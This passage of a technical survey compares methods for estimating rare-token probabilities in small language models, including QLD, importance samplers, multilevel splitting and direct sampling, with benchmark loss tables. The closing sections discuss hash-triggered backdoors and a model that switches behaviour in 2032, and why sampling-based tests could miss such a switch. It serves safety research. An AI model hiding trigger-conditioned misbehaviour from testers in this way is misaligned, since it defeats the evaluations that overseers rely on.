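| 10⁻⁶ | 4,295 | 1.5% |

Of the benchmark's 5,926 test cases, 1,310 have a reference count of 5 to 19 hits. Even at five hits, the noise is about 0.2 powers of ten, much less than the variation in QLD's errors between tokens. The noise would matter more for a method accurate to within a factor of two, and it also matters more when γ is positive, because the extra weight goes to the tokens with the least reliable references. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated their comparisons without tokens that had fewer than 20 hits, which limits the relative error in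 the reference to about 22%, and without those that had fewer than 50, which limits it to about 14%.

Random noise in the references is fairly harmless for the Itakura–Saito loss. The loss is linear in p apart from a term that doesn't involve p̂, so unbiased noise adds the same amount on average to every method's score. This doesn't hold if the weights are computed from the same noisy references, as they are in SPB when α isn't 2 or γ is positive.

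The reference probabilities for the rarest targets are also biased upward, because only tokens with at least five hits could become targets. A token with p = 10⁻⁹ gets five or more hits only 43% of the time, and it then averages 6.2 hits, which makes its reference probability about 45% too high. A perfect estimator would therefore appear to underestimate the rarest tokens slightly, and QLD's overestimation of them is, if anything, slightly larger than measured.

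Economists who forecast the volatility of asset prices face the same difficulty, because they can never observe volatility directly. They often use only loss functions that rank forecasts the same way, on average, whether the forecasts are compared with the true volatility or with an unbiased proxy. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two such loss functions can still rank the same forecasts in opposite orders, so this restriction doesn't settle which forecast is better.

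## Results against direct sampling and importance sampling

Wu and Hilton compared GLD and QLD with direct sampling and two forms of importance sampling. Both kinds of sampling run the model on real inputs and check which ones trigger the rare token. Importance sampling draws its inputs from an altered distribution in which triggering inputs are more common, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

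Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and Q(x) its probability under the altered one. Let I(x) be 1 if the model outputs the target on x and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ D(x) I(x) = Σ Q(x) × (D(x)/Q(x)) × I(x), with both sums over all inputs x.

The second sum is the average of (D(x)/Q(x)) I(x) over inputs drawn from Q. We can therefore estimate it by drawing n inputs from Q, adding up the weights D(x)/Q(x) of the triggering ones, and dividing by n. This estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives every triggering input nonzero probability.

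Suppose the model outputs the target only when three particular positions all contain the token "oak", and each does so independently with probability 1/1,000. Then p is 10⁻⁹, and direct sampling needs 100 billion runs for a 10% error. If Q raises the three probabilities to 1/2, one input in eight triggers the target. Each of these has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average over all inputs is 10⁻⁹, which equals p. Importance sampling with Q needs only 700 runs for a 10% error.

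The best possible Q samples only triggering inputs, in their original proportions. Every weight then equals p, so the estimate has zero variance. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) proves a more general form of this result. But constructing this Q would require knowing all the triggering inputs and their total probability p, which is the quantity we want to estimate, so practical methods can only approximate it.

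A poor approximation can give a wrong answer that looks reliable. Suppose the model also outputs the target when the same three positions all contain "elm". If each "elm" also has probability 1/1,000, p is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Under the Q above, which favours only "oak", the "elm" combination occurs about once in 8 billion inputs. Practically every set of runs would miss it and give an estimate near 10⁻⁹, so repeated sets would agree. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They point out that the weights in a sample can look stable even when a whole kind of triggering input is missing.

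### Reweighting each token

Wu and Hilton's simpler method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It keeps the tokens of the input independent but changes their probabilities at each position i:

Qᵢ(token) is proportional to Dᵢ(token) × exp(sᵢ(token)/T).

The score sᵢ estimates how much a token at position i raises the target's logit. To calculate it, ITGIS represents an input as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 for the token that is present and 0 everywhere else. A backward pass gives the gradient of the target's logit with respect to every entry. The difference between the gradients for two entries in a row is a linear estimate of how the logit would change if one token replaced the other. The score is the average of this gradient over many inputs.

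T is a setting of ITGIS, separate from the model's own temperature, which stays at zero. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, ITGIS multiplies the first token's probability relative to the second by 7.4 at T = 1 and by 1.5 at T = 5. Lowering T makes triggering inputs more common among the samples, but it also moves Q further from D and makes the weights less even.

The scores should be averages over inputs drawn from Q, but Q depends on the scores. ITGIS therefore starts with all scores at zero, which means the first batch comes from the original distribution. After each batch of 256 inputs, it updates the scores, giving recent batches more weight, and draws the next batch from the new Q. The final p̂ is the average of the estimates from all 256 batches.

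Averaging the gradients loses any effect that depends on a combination of tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. No single token raises the logit much on average, so ITGIS does not strongly favour any of them.

### A random walk through the inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) drops the independence of the tokens and scores whole inputs by the target's logit Mₜ(x):

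Q(x) = D(x) × exp(Mₜ(x)/T) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate it directly, since that would mean running the model on every possible input. MHIS therefore uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution with an unknown constant. The algorithm takes a random walk from input to input and, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to Q(x).

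At each step, MHIS picks a random position and proposes a new token for it, favouring tokens that are common under D and that, judging by the gradient, would raise the target's logit. It accepts the change with a probability that depends on Q for the old and new inputs and on how likely the method was to propose the change and its reverse. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding jailbreaks. MHIS takes the gradient at the current input, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. For example, if the second-last token is "cat" and repetition raises the target's logit, the gradient can favour "cat" in the last position too.

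The weight of an input is D(x)/Q(x) = Z exp(−Mₜ(x)/T). MHIS estimates Z from the walk itself, using the fact that 1/Z is the average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over inputs drawn from Q. Substituting this estimate gives

p̂ = (sum of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) over the triggering inputs visited) / (the same sum over all inputs visited).

Because of the division, p̂ is no longer exactly unbiased, and the walk has to visit non-triggering inputs as well. If it recorded only triggering inputs, the two sums would be equal and the estimate would be 1, however rare the target.

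MHIS runs 32 walks in parallel. It discards the first 1,024 steps of each and records the next 2,048, which gives 65,536 recorded inputs from 98,304 in total.

Both methods favour inputs with a high target logit, but the model outputs the target only when that logit is higher than all the others. An input that raises the target's logit but raises a competitor's even more gets a high score, even though the model doesn't output the target.

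Wu and Hilton chose T separately for each method, model and input distribution, using 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. They think more tuning would have moderately improved both methods. On hex with the four-layer model, the best setting for ITGIS was T = 5, the highest they tried, which suggests that the average gradients were a poor guide there.

### Scores after the fit

The table gives Wu and Hilton's Itakura–Saito losses, averaged over the eight input distributions. They fitted a transformation to each method's estimates before computing the losses. The constant represents direct sampling. Wu and Hilton also computed squared errors in log space, using separate fits, and the last three columns convert these into a typical factor by which an estimate was wrong.

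| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error factor, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD on average at every model size, and QLD beats GLD. The results were qualitatively the same on the four development distributions and the four held-out ones. GLD is barely better than the constant, and slightly worse on two of the 24 model-distribution pairs.

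ITGIS gets worse as the models get deeper, while MHIS does best on the deepest model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models' outputs depending more on interactions between tokens, which makes a linear approximation less accurate. Three small models are weak evidence for a trend, but this trend is what we would expect from the design of the two methods.

The averages hide large differences between distributions. MHIS has the lowest loss in the comparison, 0.55, on icl with the four-layer model. There, ITGIS scores 2.30, little better than the constant's 2.50. On Spanish text, however, ITGIS has a lower loss than MHIS at every model size.

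QLD beats both importance samplers on only one of the 24 pairings, Spanish text with one layer, where it scores 1.56 against 1.64 for ITGIS and 2.15 for MHIS. Even there, ITGIS is ahead on log-space squared error. QLD does worse than GLD on hex, camel (the capitalised Python tokens) and icl with four layers, and on camel with two layers. On all four pairings, QLD's loss is within 0.15 of the constant baseline's, so recombining the activations gave almost no information about which tokens were rarer.

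### Scores without the fit

Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates of QLD, ITGIS and MHIS on the same benchmark with the SPB loss, using a corrected version of QLD. They did not re-score GLD or the constant. The table gives the averages at γ = 0.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
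| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

At α = 1.5, the order reverses, and QLD beats both importance samplers on 22 of the 24 pairings. The exceptions are icl with one and two layers, where ITGIS is ahead. At α = 2, QLD beats both on all 24.

Three things changed between the two comparisons. The most visible is the treatment of zero estimates, which the importance samplers often return for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's fit replaced every zero with a positive constant. If p is 10⁻⁸ and the constant is 2 × 10⁻⁸, the penalty for never finding the target is only 0.2. Without the fit, the penalty for the same zero is about 103 at α = 1.5.

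Removing the fit also exposes errors in positive estimates, including QLD's, which tend to be too high. The SPB loss at α = 2 is almost the same as the Itakura–Saito loss, so we can compare the old and new scores directly. QLD's raw loss is between 3 and 7 on 16 of the 24 pairings, but its fitted losses are all below 2.8. The importance samplers' losses rise far more, from below 2.7 to between 1,500 and 1.6 million.

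Zero estimates cannot account for all of the importance samplers' losses. At α = 2, a zero estimate adds so much loss that the average losses limit how many targets can have had one. A rough calculation, assuming targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, shows that zeros explain at most about half of the losses at α = 1.5. The rest must come from positive estimates that were far from the truth, such as those from samples that contained only a few, unusual triggering inputs.

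The remaining change is the correction to QLD's code. Each projection in the search for the shortest accepting vector ends exactly on the boundary of a half-space. The code should have ignored tiny violations of this boundary, but it counted points on the boundary, or just inside it, as outside. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in this tolerance check after running their experiments and did not expect them to matter. Parulekar and Liu say the correction improved QLD's performance, but they do not report by how much.

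Their study therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed. The correction affects only QLD, so it can't explain why the importance samplers' scores became so much worse. But nobody has reported scores for the corrected QLD with the fit or the original QLD without it, so the corrected QLD might also have done better in Wu and Hilton's comparison.

The size of the reversal also depends on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. The importance samplers' position relative to the other methods changed at the largest values of ε that Parulekar and Liu tried.

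Two simple baselines help to interpret the raw scores at α = 1.5. Direct sampling with 2¹⁶ runs would score roughly 500 to 600, depending on how the targets are spread over the range. MHIS is only slightly better than this on the two smaller models, and ITGIS is no better on the four-layer model. Guessing 10⁻⁷, the logarithmic midpoint of the benchmark's range, for every token would score about 5, far better than QLD's 47 to 67.

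The guess has an advantage because it uses a range known in advance, but its score still shows how inaccurate QLD's raw estimates are. Those estimates do contain enough information to beat a constant after the fit. On the one-layer model, QLD's loss is 139 for targets with 5 to 19 hits in the reference runs and 14 for those with at least 2,000. Overestimating every probability by a factor of about 5,000 in the first group and 80 in the second would give the same losses. QLD's estimates thus tend to be higher for more common tokens, but they vary much less than the true probabilities.

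The fitted scores, which favour importance sampling, are more informative for someone who has reference probabilities for similar tokens or only needs to rank tokens by rarity. Someone with a single output and no references has only the raw estimate. In that case, QLD will probably overstate the risk, while an importance sampler may return zero, which gives little information about how small the probability is.

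### Costs with many targets

In both comparisons, each method uses about the same number of runs per target token, but QLD can reuse the same 2¹⁶ runs for every target, while importance sampling needs new runs for each one. For 256 targets, ITGIS makes 2²⁴ runs (about 16.8 million), and MHIS makes 1.5 times as many.

On the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu measured a median of 1.3 seconds per target for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS. QLD's figure excludes the time to collect the shared pool. At these rates, 256 targets would take QLD about six minutes, ITGIS about five hours and MHIS more than nine hours.

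Direct sampling can share its runs among targets as well, so a fairer rival to importance sampling on 256 targets is direct sampling with all 2²⁴ runs:

| True probability p | Expected hits in 2²⁴ runs | Chance of at least one hit | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 168 | almost 100% | 8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 17 | almost 100% | 24% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 | 81% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.17 | 15% | 240% |
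| 10⁻⁹ | 0.017 | 1.7% | 770% |

With this many runs, direct sampling would find about 60% of targets whose probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 6% for 2¹⁶ runs.

We can also estimate direct sampling's Itakura–Saito loss by replacing the zeros with the best constant, as in Wu and Hilton's fit. The loss is about 2.3 with 2¹⁶ runs, 1.3 with 2²⁰ and 0.4 with 2²⁴, the last of which is much lower than any average in the benchmark. With pooled runs, direct sampling overtakes the importance samplers at about ten targets, even before counting the importance samplers' backward passes. Without the fit, at α = 1.5, direct sampling would score about 45 with 2²⁴ runs, which is close to QLD and far better than both importance samplers.

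QLD's advantage also shrinks when we count all its arithmetic. On the two-layer model, finding the intervals for 256 targets takes as many operations as 2.4 million runs of the model. Direct sampling with that many runs would have a loss of about 1.0, compared with QLD's 2.09. The operations equal so many runs partly because the benchmark's models are so small. For each remainder, most of QLD's computation is a multiplication by the unembedding matrix, which is only a tiny part of a run through a large model. With a large model, QLD could handle hundreds of targets with little more computation than the shared runs require, although nobody has tested how accurate it would be.

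Importance sampling therefore makes most sense when only a few outputs matter, as is likely with a specific and serious failure. Direct sampling can use the same runs for every target, but this saves little when there are few targets. Unlike QLD and GLD, importance sampling also provides, with every positive estimate, actual triggering inputs that a developer can read, check and train on.

### Importance sampling of whole completions

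*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to complete replies, with the prompt fixed and the reply sampled at random. Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or let the original model take over partway through the reply. They tested five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 directly sampled replies, but 10,000 replies are too few to verify probabilities much below 10⁻⁴.

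*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk, as MHIS does, but through completions. Each step cuts the current completion at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result. The paper tests this on a model that has only 8 million parameters and writes children's stories, and one of the rare events is text that is very hard to read. The walk reached completions orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did with about as many generated tokens. But it found no hits when Yang and colleagues tried it on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Their own method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. For tokens with less than a 10⁻⁷ chance of appearing anywhere in a reply, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. Without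 altering the model, Liu and colleagues pause generation at intervals, copy the partial replies that seem most likely to lead to the event, drop some of the others, and reweight the replies so that the estimate stays unbiased.

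## Sampling from a fitted heavy-tailed distribution

Parulekar and Liu's own estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), assumes an explicit probability distribution for the activations instead of using recombination. It then estimates the share of that distribution that leads to the target token. Because this share is tiny, GA-AMLS estimates it in stages, repeatedly keeping the samples with the highest margins and spreading them out again.

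### The assumed distribution

Like QLD, GA-AMLS runs the model on 65,536 inputs and whitens the activations, but it takes them from just before the final normalisation. Activations there can have any length, so random changes to them don't violate the fixed length that normalisation imposes. GA-AMLS finds the margin of a synthetic activation by undoing the whitening, then applying the model's own normalisation and unembedding.

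The method assumes that the 512 whitened coordinates are independent and that each follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, whose density at u is proportional to (1 + u²/5)⁻³. The fitted distribution depends on the sampled activations only through their mean and covariances. Parulekar and Liu chose the Student-t shape in tuning runs.

This assumption is in one way stronger than QLD's. QLD treats one component as independent of the other 511 dimensions but takes the shape of both distributions from real activations. GA-AMLS treats all 512 coordinates as independent of each other and also assumes the shape of their distributions. However, GA-AMLS uses a single distribution for every target, whereas QLD needs a new independence assumption for each one.

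In the published algorithm, each Student-t distribution has a scale of 1 and therefore a variance of 5/3. The whitened activations have a variance of 1, so the assumed distribution is wider than the data as well as heavier-tailed. Ignoring the normalisation, suppose that the model outputs the target when some weighted sum of the coordinates is at least six standard deviations above its mean. If the activations were normal, p would be 10⁻⁹. If the sum gives all 512 coordinates equal weight, the assumed distribution gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Averaging over so many coordinates makes the sum nearly normal, so most of the increase comes from the extra width. If the sum consists of one coordinate, it keeps the heavy tail of the Student-t distribution, and the probability is 9 × 10⁻⁴.

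The GA-AMLS estimate therefore depends on how the important directions line up with the coordinate axes. Whitening fixes these axes only up to a rotation, so two equally valid whitening matrices could give different GA-AMLS estimates. QLD estimates are unaffected by the rotation.

### Raising the threshold

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K below zero,

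Pr(m > 0) = Pr(m > L₁) × Pr(m > L₂, given m > L₁) × … × Pr(m > 0, given m > L_K).

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to physicists of the 1950s, who used it to study particles passing through matter and the shapes of long molecules. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied it to image classifiers by changing the input images. Parulekar and Liu work with activations because text is harder to change gradually.

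GA-AMLS keeps 2,000 samples at a time. At each stage it sets the threshold so that the 40% with the highest margins survive. It draws 2,000 copies from the 800 survivors, moves each copy at random so that the copies differ, and starts the next stage. When the next threshold would be above zero, it uses zero instead and computes the fraction of samples that reach it. The estimate p̂ is the product of the surviving fractions from all stages.

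Suppose there were only ten samples, with margins of −15, −13, −12, −11, −10, −9, −8, −6, −5 and −3. GA-AMLS keeps the best four, so the first threshold is −8. After the copying and moving steps, all ten margins are at least −8. The second threshold is the fourth-highest of these, say −3. If five of the next ten margins are above zero, the fourth-highest is positive, so GA-AMLS uses zero as the last threshold. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, although none of the original samples had a positive margin.

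A token with p = 10⁻⁹ takes 23 stages. The first 22 reach a probability of 0.4²², or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, and 57% of the samples survive the last. The table also gives the smallest relative error possible with 2,000 samples, assuming the moved copies are as good as fresh, independent samples.

| Probability | Stages at 40% | Fraction in the last stage | Smallest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 60% | 10% |
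| 10⁻⁷ | 17 | 58% | 11% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 22 | 57% | 13% |

Direct sampling would need about 59 billion runs for a 13% error at 10⁻⁹. The error of splitting grows so slowly because multiplying the probability by 0.4 adds only one stage. The thresholds are chosen from the samples, but Cérou and Guyader prove that for large samples this is as precise as fixing the best thresholds in advance.

This precision applies to the probability under the assumed distribution, which may be far from p. In Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs, the typical standard deviation between repeats was at most 0.10 powers of ten, or about 25%. In at least one group it was 0.00, well below the minimum in the table, so some repeats were probably not independent. The errors varied much more between tokens, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. The upper end may be somewhat inflated,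 because some tokens were chosen for the repeats after their probabilities had been greatly underestimated.

### Moving the survivors

Copying survivors adds no new information, so GA-AMLS moves each copy 900 times per stage. It uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes replacing u with

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the assumed density, h sets the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. The middle term pulls each coordinate towards zero with a strength of 6u/(5 + u²). This pull is greatest at about 2.2 and weakens further out. At u = 10 it is about 0.6, whereas for a normal distribution it would be 10.

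The gradient in the method's name is the gradient of this density, so it does not push proposals toward a higher margin. GA-AMLS rejects any proposal whose margin is below the current threshold and accepts the others with a probability that keeps the samples distributed according to π within the region above the threshold. The samples approach the target only because the threshold rises. In tuning runs, a plain random walk without the gradient had about twice the loss, even with twice as many steps.

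The initial 2,000 samples are real activations, so the first threshold and the first factor of 0.4 reflect the true distribution of margins. The assumed distribution affects the estimate only once the survivors start to move. An error in its overall level therefore matters less than an error in how quickly it decays between the first threshold and zero.

Parulekar and Liu checked whether 900 moves were enough. In the runs they examined, a sample's margin became practically unrelated to its earlier values within tens of moves. The acceptance rate was also close to its 57% target, even in runs that ended with severe underestimates. This suggests that the errors come mainly from the assumed distribution. But the check followed only the margin, which could become unrelated to its starting value even if the samples missed part of the region.

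### Scores against QLD

The table gives average SPB losses on the benchmark, with QLD's scores repeated for comparison.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |

At α = 1.5, where the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD on 20 of the 24 pairings of model and input distribution. The four exceptions are hex and english on the two-layer and four-layer models. The near tie in average loss on the two-layer model is due to hex alone, where the loss is 273 for GA-AMLS and 66 for QLD. Without hex, the averages would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

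These scores are still poor, well above the loss of about 5 from always guessing 10⁻⁷. A method would get a loss of 17 if every estimate were about a hundred times too high or too low.

At α = 2, QLD wins on all 24 pairings because it usually overestimates, and this loss penalises large underestimates far more than large overestimates. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth on average, but some are too high and others too low, and the few that are far too low dominate its score.

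The ranking also depends on how rare the tokens are. Parulekar and Liu grouped the targets by their number of hits in the 2³² reference runs and computed the loss at α = 1.5 for each group.

| Reference hits | GA-AMLS, 1 layer | QLD, 1 layer | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 4 layers | QLD, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–19 | 18 | 139 | 18 | 108 | 19 | 95 |
| 20–49 | 19 | 96 | 17 | 76 | 16 | 72 |
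| 50–199 | 16 | 73 | 21 | 51 | 12 | 45 |
| 200–1,999 | 21 | 34 | 28 | 36 | 20 | 33 |
| 2,000 or more | 13 | 14 | 89 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

On the two larger models, QLD beats GA-AMLS on the least rare tokens, those with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Elsewhere GA-AMLS is ahead, and its advantage is largest for the rarest tokens. Noise in the reference probabilities cannot explain this pattern, since GA-AMLS also leads clearly among tokens with 50 to 199 hits, whose references have a relative error of at most 14%. But the noisiest targets contribute to its lead in the overall averages. When Parulekar and Liu left out targets with few hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model, and its performance relative to QLD worsened most on the two-layer model.

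### Heavier and lighter tails

Because the distribution is explicit, one can change it and see what happens to the estimates. Parulekar and Liu did this for 12 tokens from each of three input distributions on the two-layer model, with one run per token. They counted how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The results for hex were:

| Degrees of freedom | Variance of each coordinate | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
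|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| 10 | 1.25 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Infinite (normal) | 1 | 11 of 12 (92%) |

On the other two distributions, english and colon (the Python sequences that end in a colon), the choice made little difference.

Even with 12 tokens, the difference between 1 failure and 11 is too large to be chance. The difference between 0 and 1 means little, since 1 failure in 12 is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.2% to 38%. The test also didn't count overestimates, so a distribution wide enough to make every token seem common would have passed with no failures. The results therefore don't show that 3 degrees of freedom would be a better choice than 5.

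Parulekar and Liu attribute the differences to the thickness of the tails. But if the scale stayed at 1 throughout, as the published algorithm suggests, the variance also changed. Testing a normal distribution with a variance of 5/3 would show how much of the improvement comes from the larger variance alone.

A second test checked the independence assumption by using a joint Student-t distribution, also with 5 degrees of freedom, in which the coordinates share a heavy tail. This removed the one failure on hex, cutting the failure rate from 8% to 0%. Each coordinate has the same variance under both distributions, so width cannot explain the change. A joint Student-t distribution also does not depend on the direction of the axes.

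Such tests are the main advantage of GA-AMLS over recombination. GA-AMLS makes its assumption in a formula that anyone can compare with real activations and replace, whereas QLD's independence assumption is built into the way it pairs activations and can't be adjusted. GA-AMLS still assumes independence, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, and neither its stages nor its random moves can correct a distribution that gives the accepting region the wrong probability.

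### Splitting with real inputs

Splitting doesn't require a fitted distribution if one can sample from the true one. Liu and colleagues copy and drop partial replies during generation, but sample every new token from the original model. They prove that their estimate is unbiased however they group the partial replies, though a poor grouping makes it noisier. In GA-AMLS, a poor choice of distribution biases the estimate.

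Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make whole prompts suitable for splitting. They draw a vector from a normal distribution and convert it into a prompt with a fixed rule that finds the nearest tokens in another model's embedding table. Small changes to the vector then produce related prompts. The vector is normal by construction, so the method needs no assumption about activations and can test models available only through an interface. For example, they used 3,700 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, to estimate a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ that it would generate at least 6,000 tokens.

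Eshra and colleagues also ran direct sampling in four configurations, and their average estimates fell within the resulting 95% confidence intervals. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events. The estimated probabilities also apply to prompts made of nearest tokens, which are unlike anything a user would type. GA-AMLS can start from activations on any kind of text, but it requires a guess about how those activations are distributed in the tail.

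### Running time

GA-AMLS took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target. On the two-layer model, the median time was 408 seconds for GA-AMLS and 1.3 seconds for QLD, so 256 targets would take 29 hours instead of about six minutes. Importance sampling was three to seven times faster than GA-AMLS.

The random moves account for the computation. For a token with p = 10⁻⁹, 2,000 samples with 900 moves per sample in each of up to 23 stages come to as many as 41 million moves. Each move means computing a new margin, which requires the logits of all 48,262 tokens.

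GA-AMLS uses as many operations for one target on the two-layer model as running the model directly about 7.6 million times. That many direct samples would have a 53% chance of including a token with p = 10⁻⁷ at least once, but only a 7% chance for one with p = 10⁻⁸. GA-AMLS can therefore estimate the probability of a single very rare token when direct sampling would probably return zero.

For 256 targets, direct sampling would get 1.9 billion shared runs under the same comparison, nearly half as many as Wu and Hilton used for the reference probabilities. Those runs would produce an average of 19 hits for a token with p = 10⁻⁸ and two for one with p = 10⁻⁹, making direct sampling far more accurate than GA-AMLS. A run through a large model takes much more compute than calculating one margin, so the comparison would be more favourable to GA-AMLS for a larger model if the assumed distribution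 fitted that model's activations equally well.

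## When no triggering input can be found

Tail extrapolation's scores are mixed at best. The main argument for it is that importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if it finds at least one triggering input, whereas Wu and Hilton want estimators that work even when nobody can find one.

### A hash that nobody can reverse

Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits. A computer can calculate it quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that has a given hash. Changing one character of the text unpredictably changes about half of the bits, so an input whose hash is nearly right is no better a starting point than any other. A random walk like the one in MHIS would therefore have nothing to guide it toward the right input, and importance sampling would do no better than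 direct sampling.

The probability is nevertheless easy to estimate. Hashes of random texts behave like random strings, so each possible output has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸.

A smaller version shows how recombining samples could achieve something similar. Suppose a target token has one serious competitor and beats it only when the first 30 bits of the hash are all zero, and the margin depends on how many of the 30 are zero. Then p is 2⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. In 65,536 runs, the first 15 bits are all zero about twice, and so are the next 15, almost certainly on different runs. Pairing each run's count of zeros in the first 15 bits with every run's count in the next 15 gives 4.3 billion pairs. About four of them have 30 zeros, a proportion that matches p. A search through inputs would take about a billion runs to find a single case.

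However, QLD would not produce this split. With only one competitor, its direction would follow the count of all 30 bits, so it would do no better than direct sampling. The example is therefore stronger evidence for recombination in general than for QLD.

A hash can also hide a danger that the estimate misses. Suppose someone builds a model that misbehaves whenever the hash of its input equals a stored value. An estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ would be reasonable for random inputs, but anyone who knew an input with that hash could trigger the misbehaviour at will. Hilton acknowledges that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a model contains such a backdoor. An estimator might need what he calls "advice", extra information that reveals the hidden structure.

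### A model that changes in 2032

Hilton's example of a model that changes its behaviour in 2032 is closer to the failures people worry about. Testers could change the dates on old news articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and keep behaving normally. Hilton hopes a method that examines the model's internals could find the branch that leads to the other behaviour.

In one thought experiment, a model misbehaves if three particular neurons fire at once. One responds to the president's name, and the other two respond to other details. Even if testers have no document that makes all three fire together, an estimator could use the model's weights to predict what would happen if they did.

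Suppose the testers randomise the details in their documents, and each neuron fires on one document in 1,000, independently of the others. In 65,536 runs, each neuron fires about 66 times, which is enough to measure its frequency. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ that all three fire on the same document, although the sample almost certainly contains no such document. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) makes the same argument with three independent conditions that each hold for one input in a million. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate their joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸, whereas direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

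QLD would probably miss the 2032 behaviour. Suppose a second model is identical except that it lacks the branch. If no sampled input triggers the branch, the two models produce the same final activations on the whole sample. They also have the same unembedding matrix, so QLD has the same data for both and must give the same estimate. That estimate might be positive, but it would not depend on the branch. The same argument applies to GLD and GA-AMLS.

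QLD can work only if the effects of the three neurons reach the final activation separately. Suppose each neuron adds 4 to the target's margin, which is otherwise −10, so the target is the top token only when all three fire. QLD combines parts from two runs, so at least one of those runs must have two of the neurons firing. A sample of 65,536 runs has only about an 18% chance of containing such a run. Recombining three parts instead of two would help, but a switch to entirely different behaviour would probably happen in an earlier layer anyway. Hilton said he hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

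### Training against the estimate

Wu and Hilton also see extrapolation as a possible way to make rare failures less likely. If an estimate is a differentiable function of the model's weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, which has nothing to train on when the sampler finds no triggering input.

An extrapolated estimate could provide a training signal even when no triggering input can be found. For the earlier token whose margins have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, a fitted normal distribution gives an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Training that lowers the mean to −12 reduces the estimate to 10⁻⁹, and every ordinary input contributes to the gradient. QLD would need modification first, because its estimate is a count of accepted pairs. Most tiny changes to the weights don't alter that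 count, so they give gradient descent no direction.

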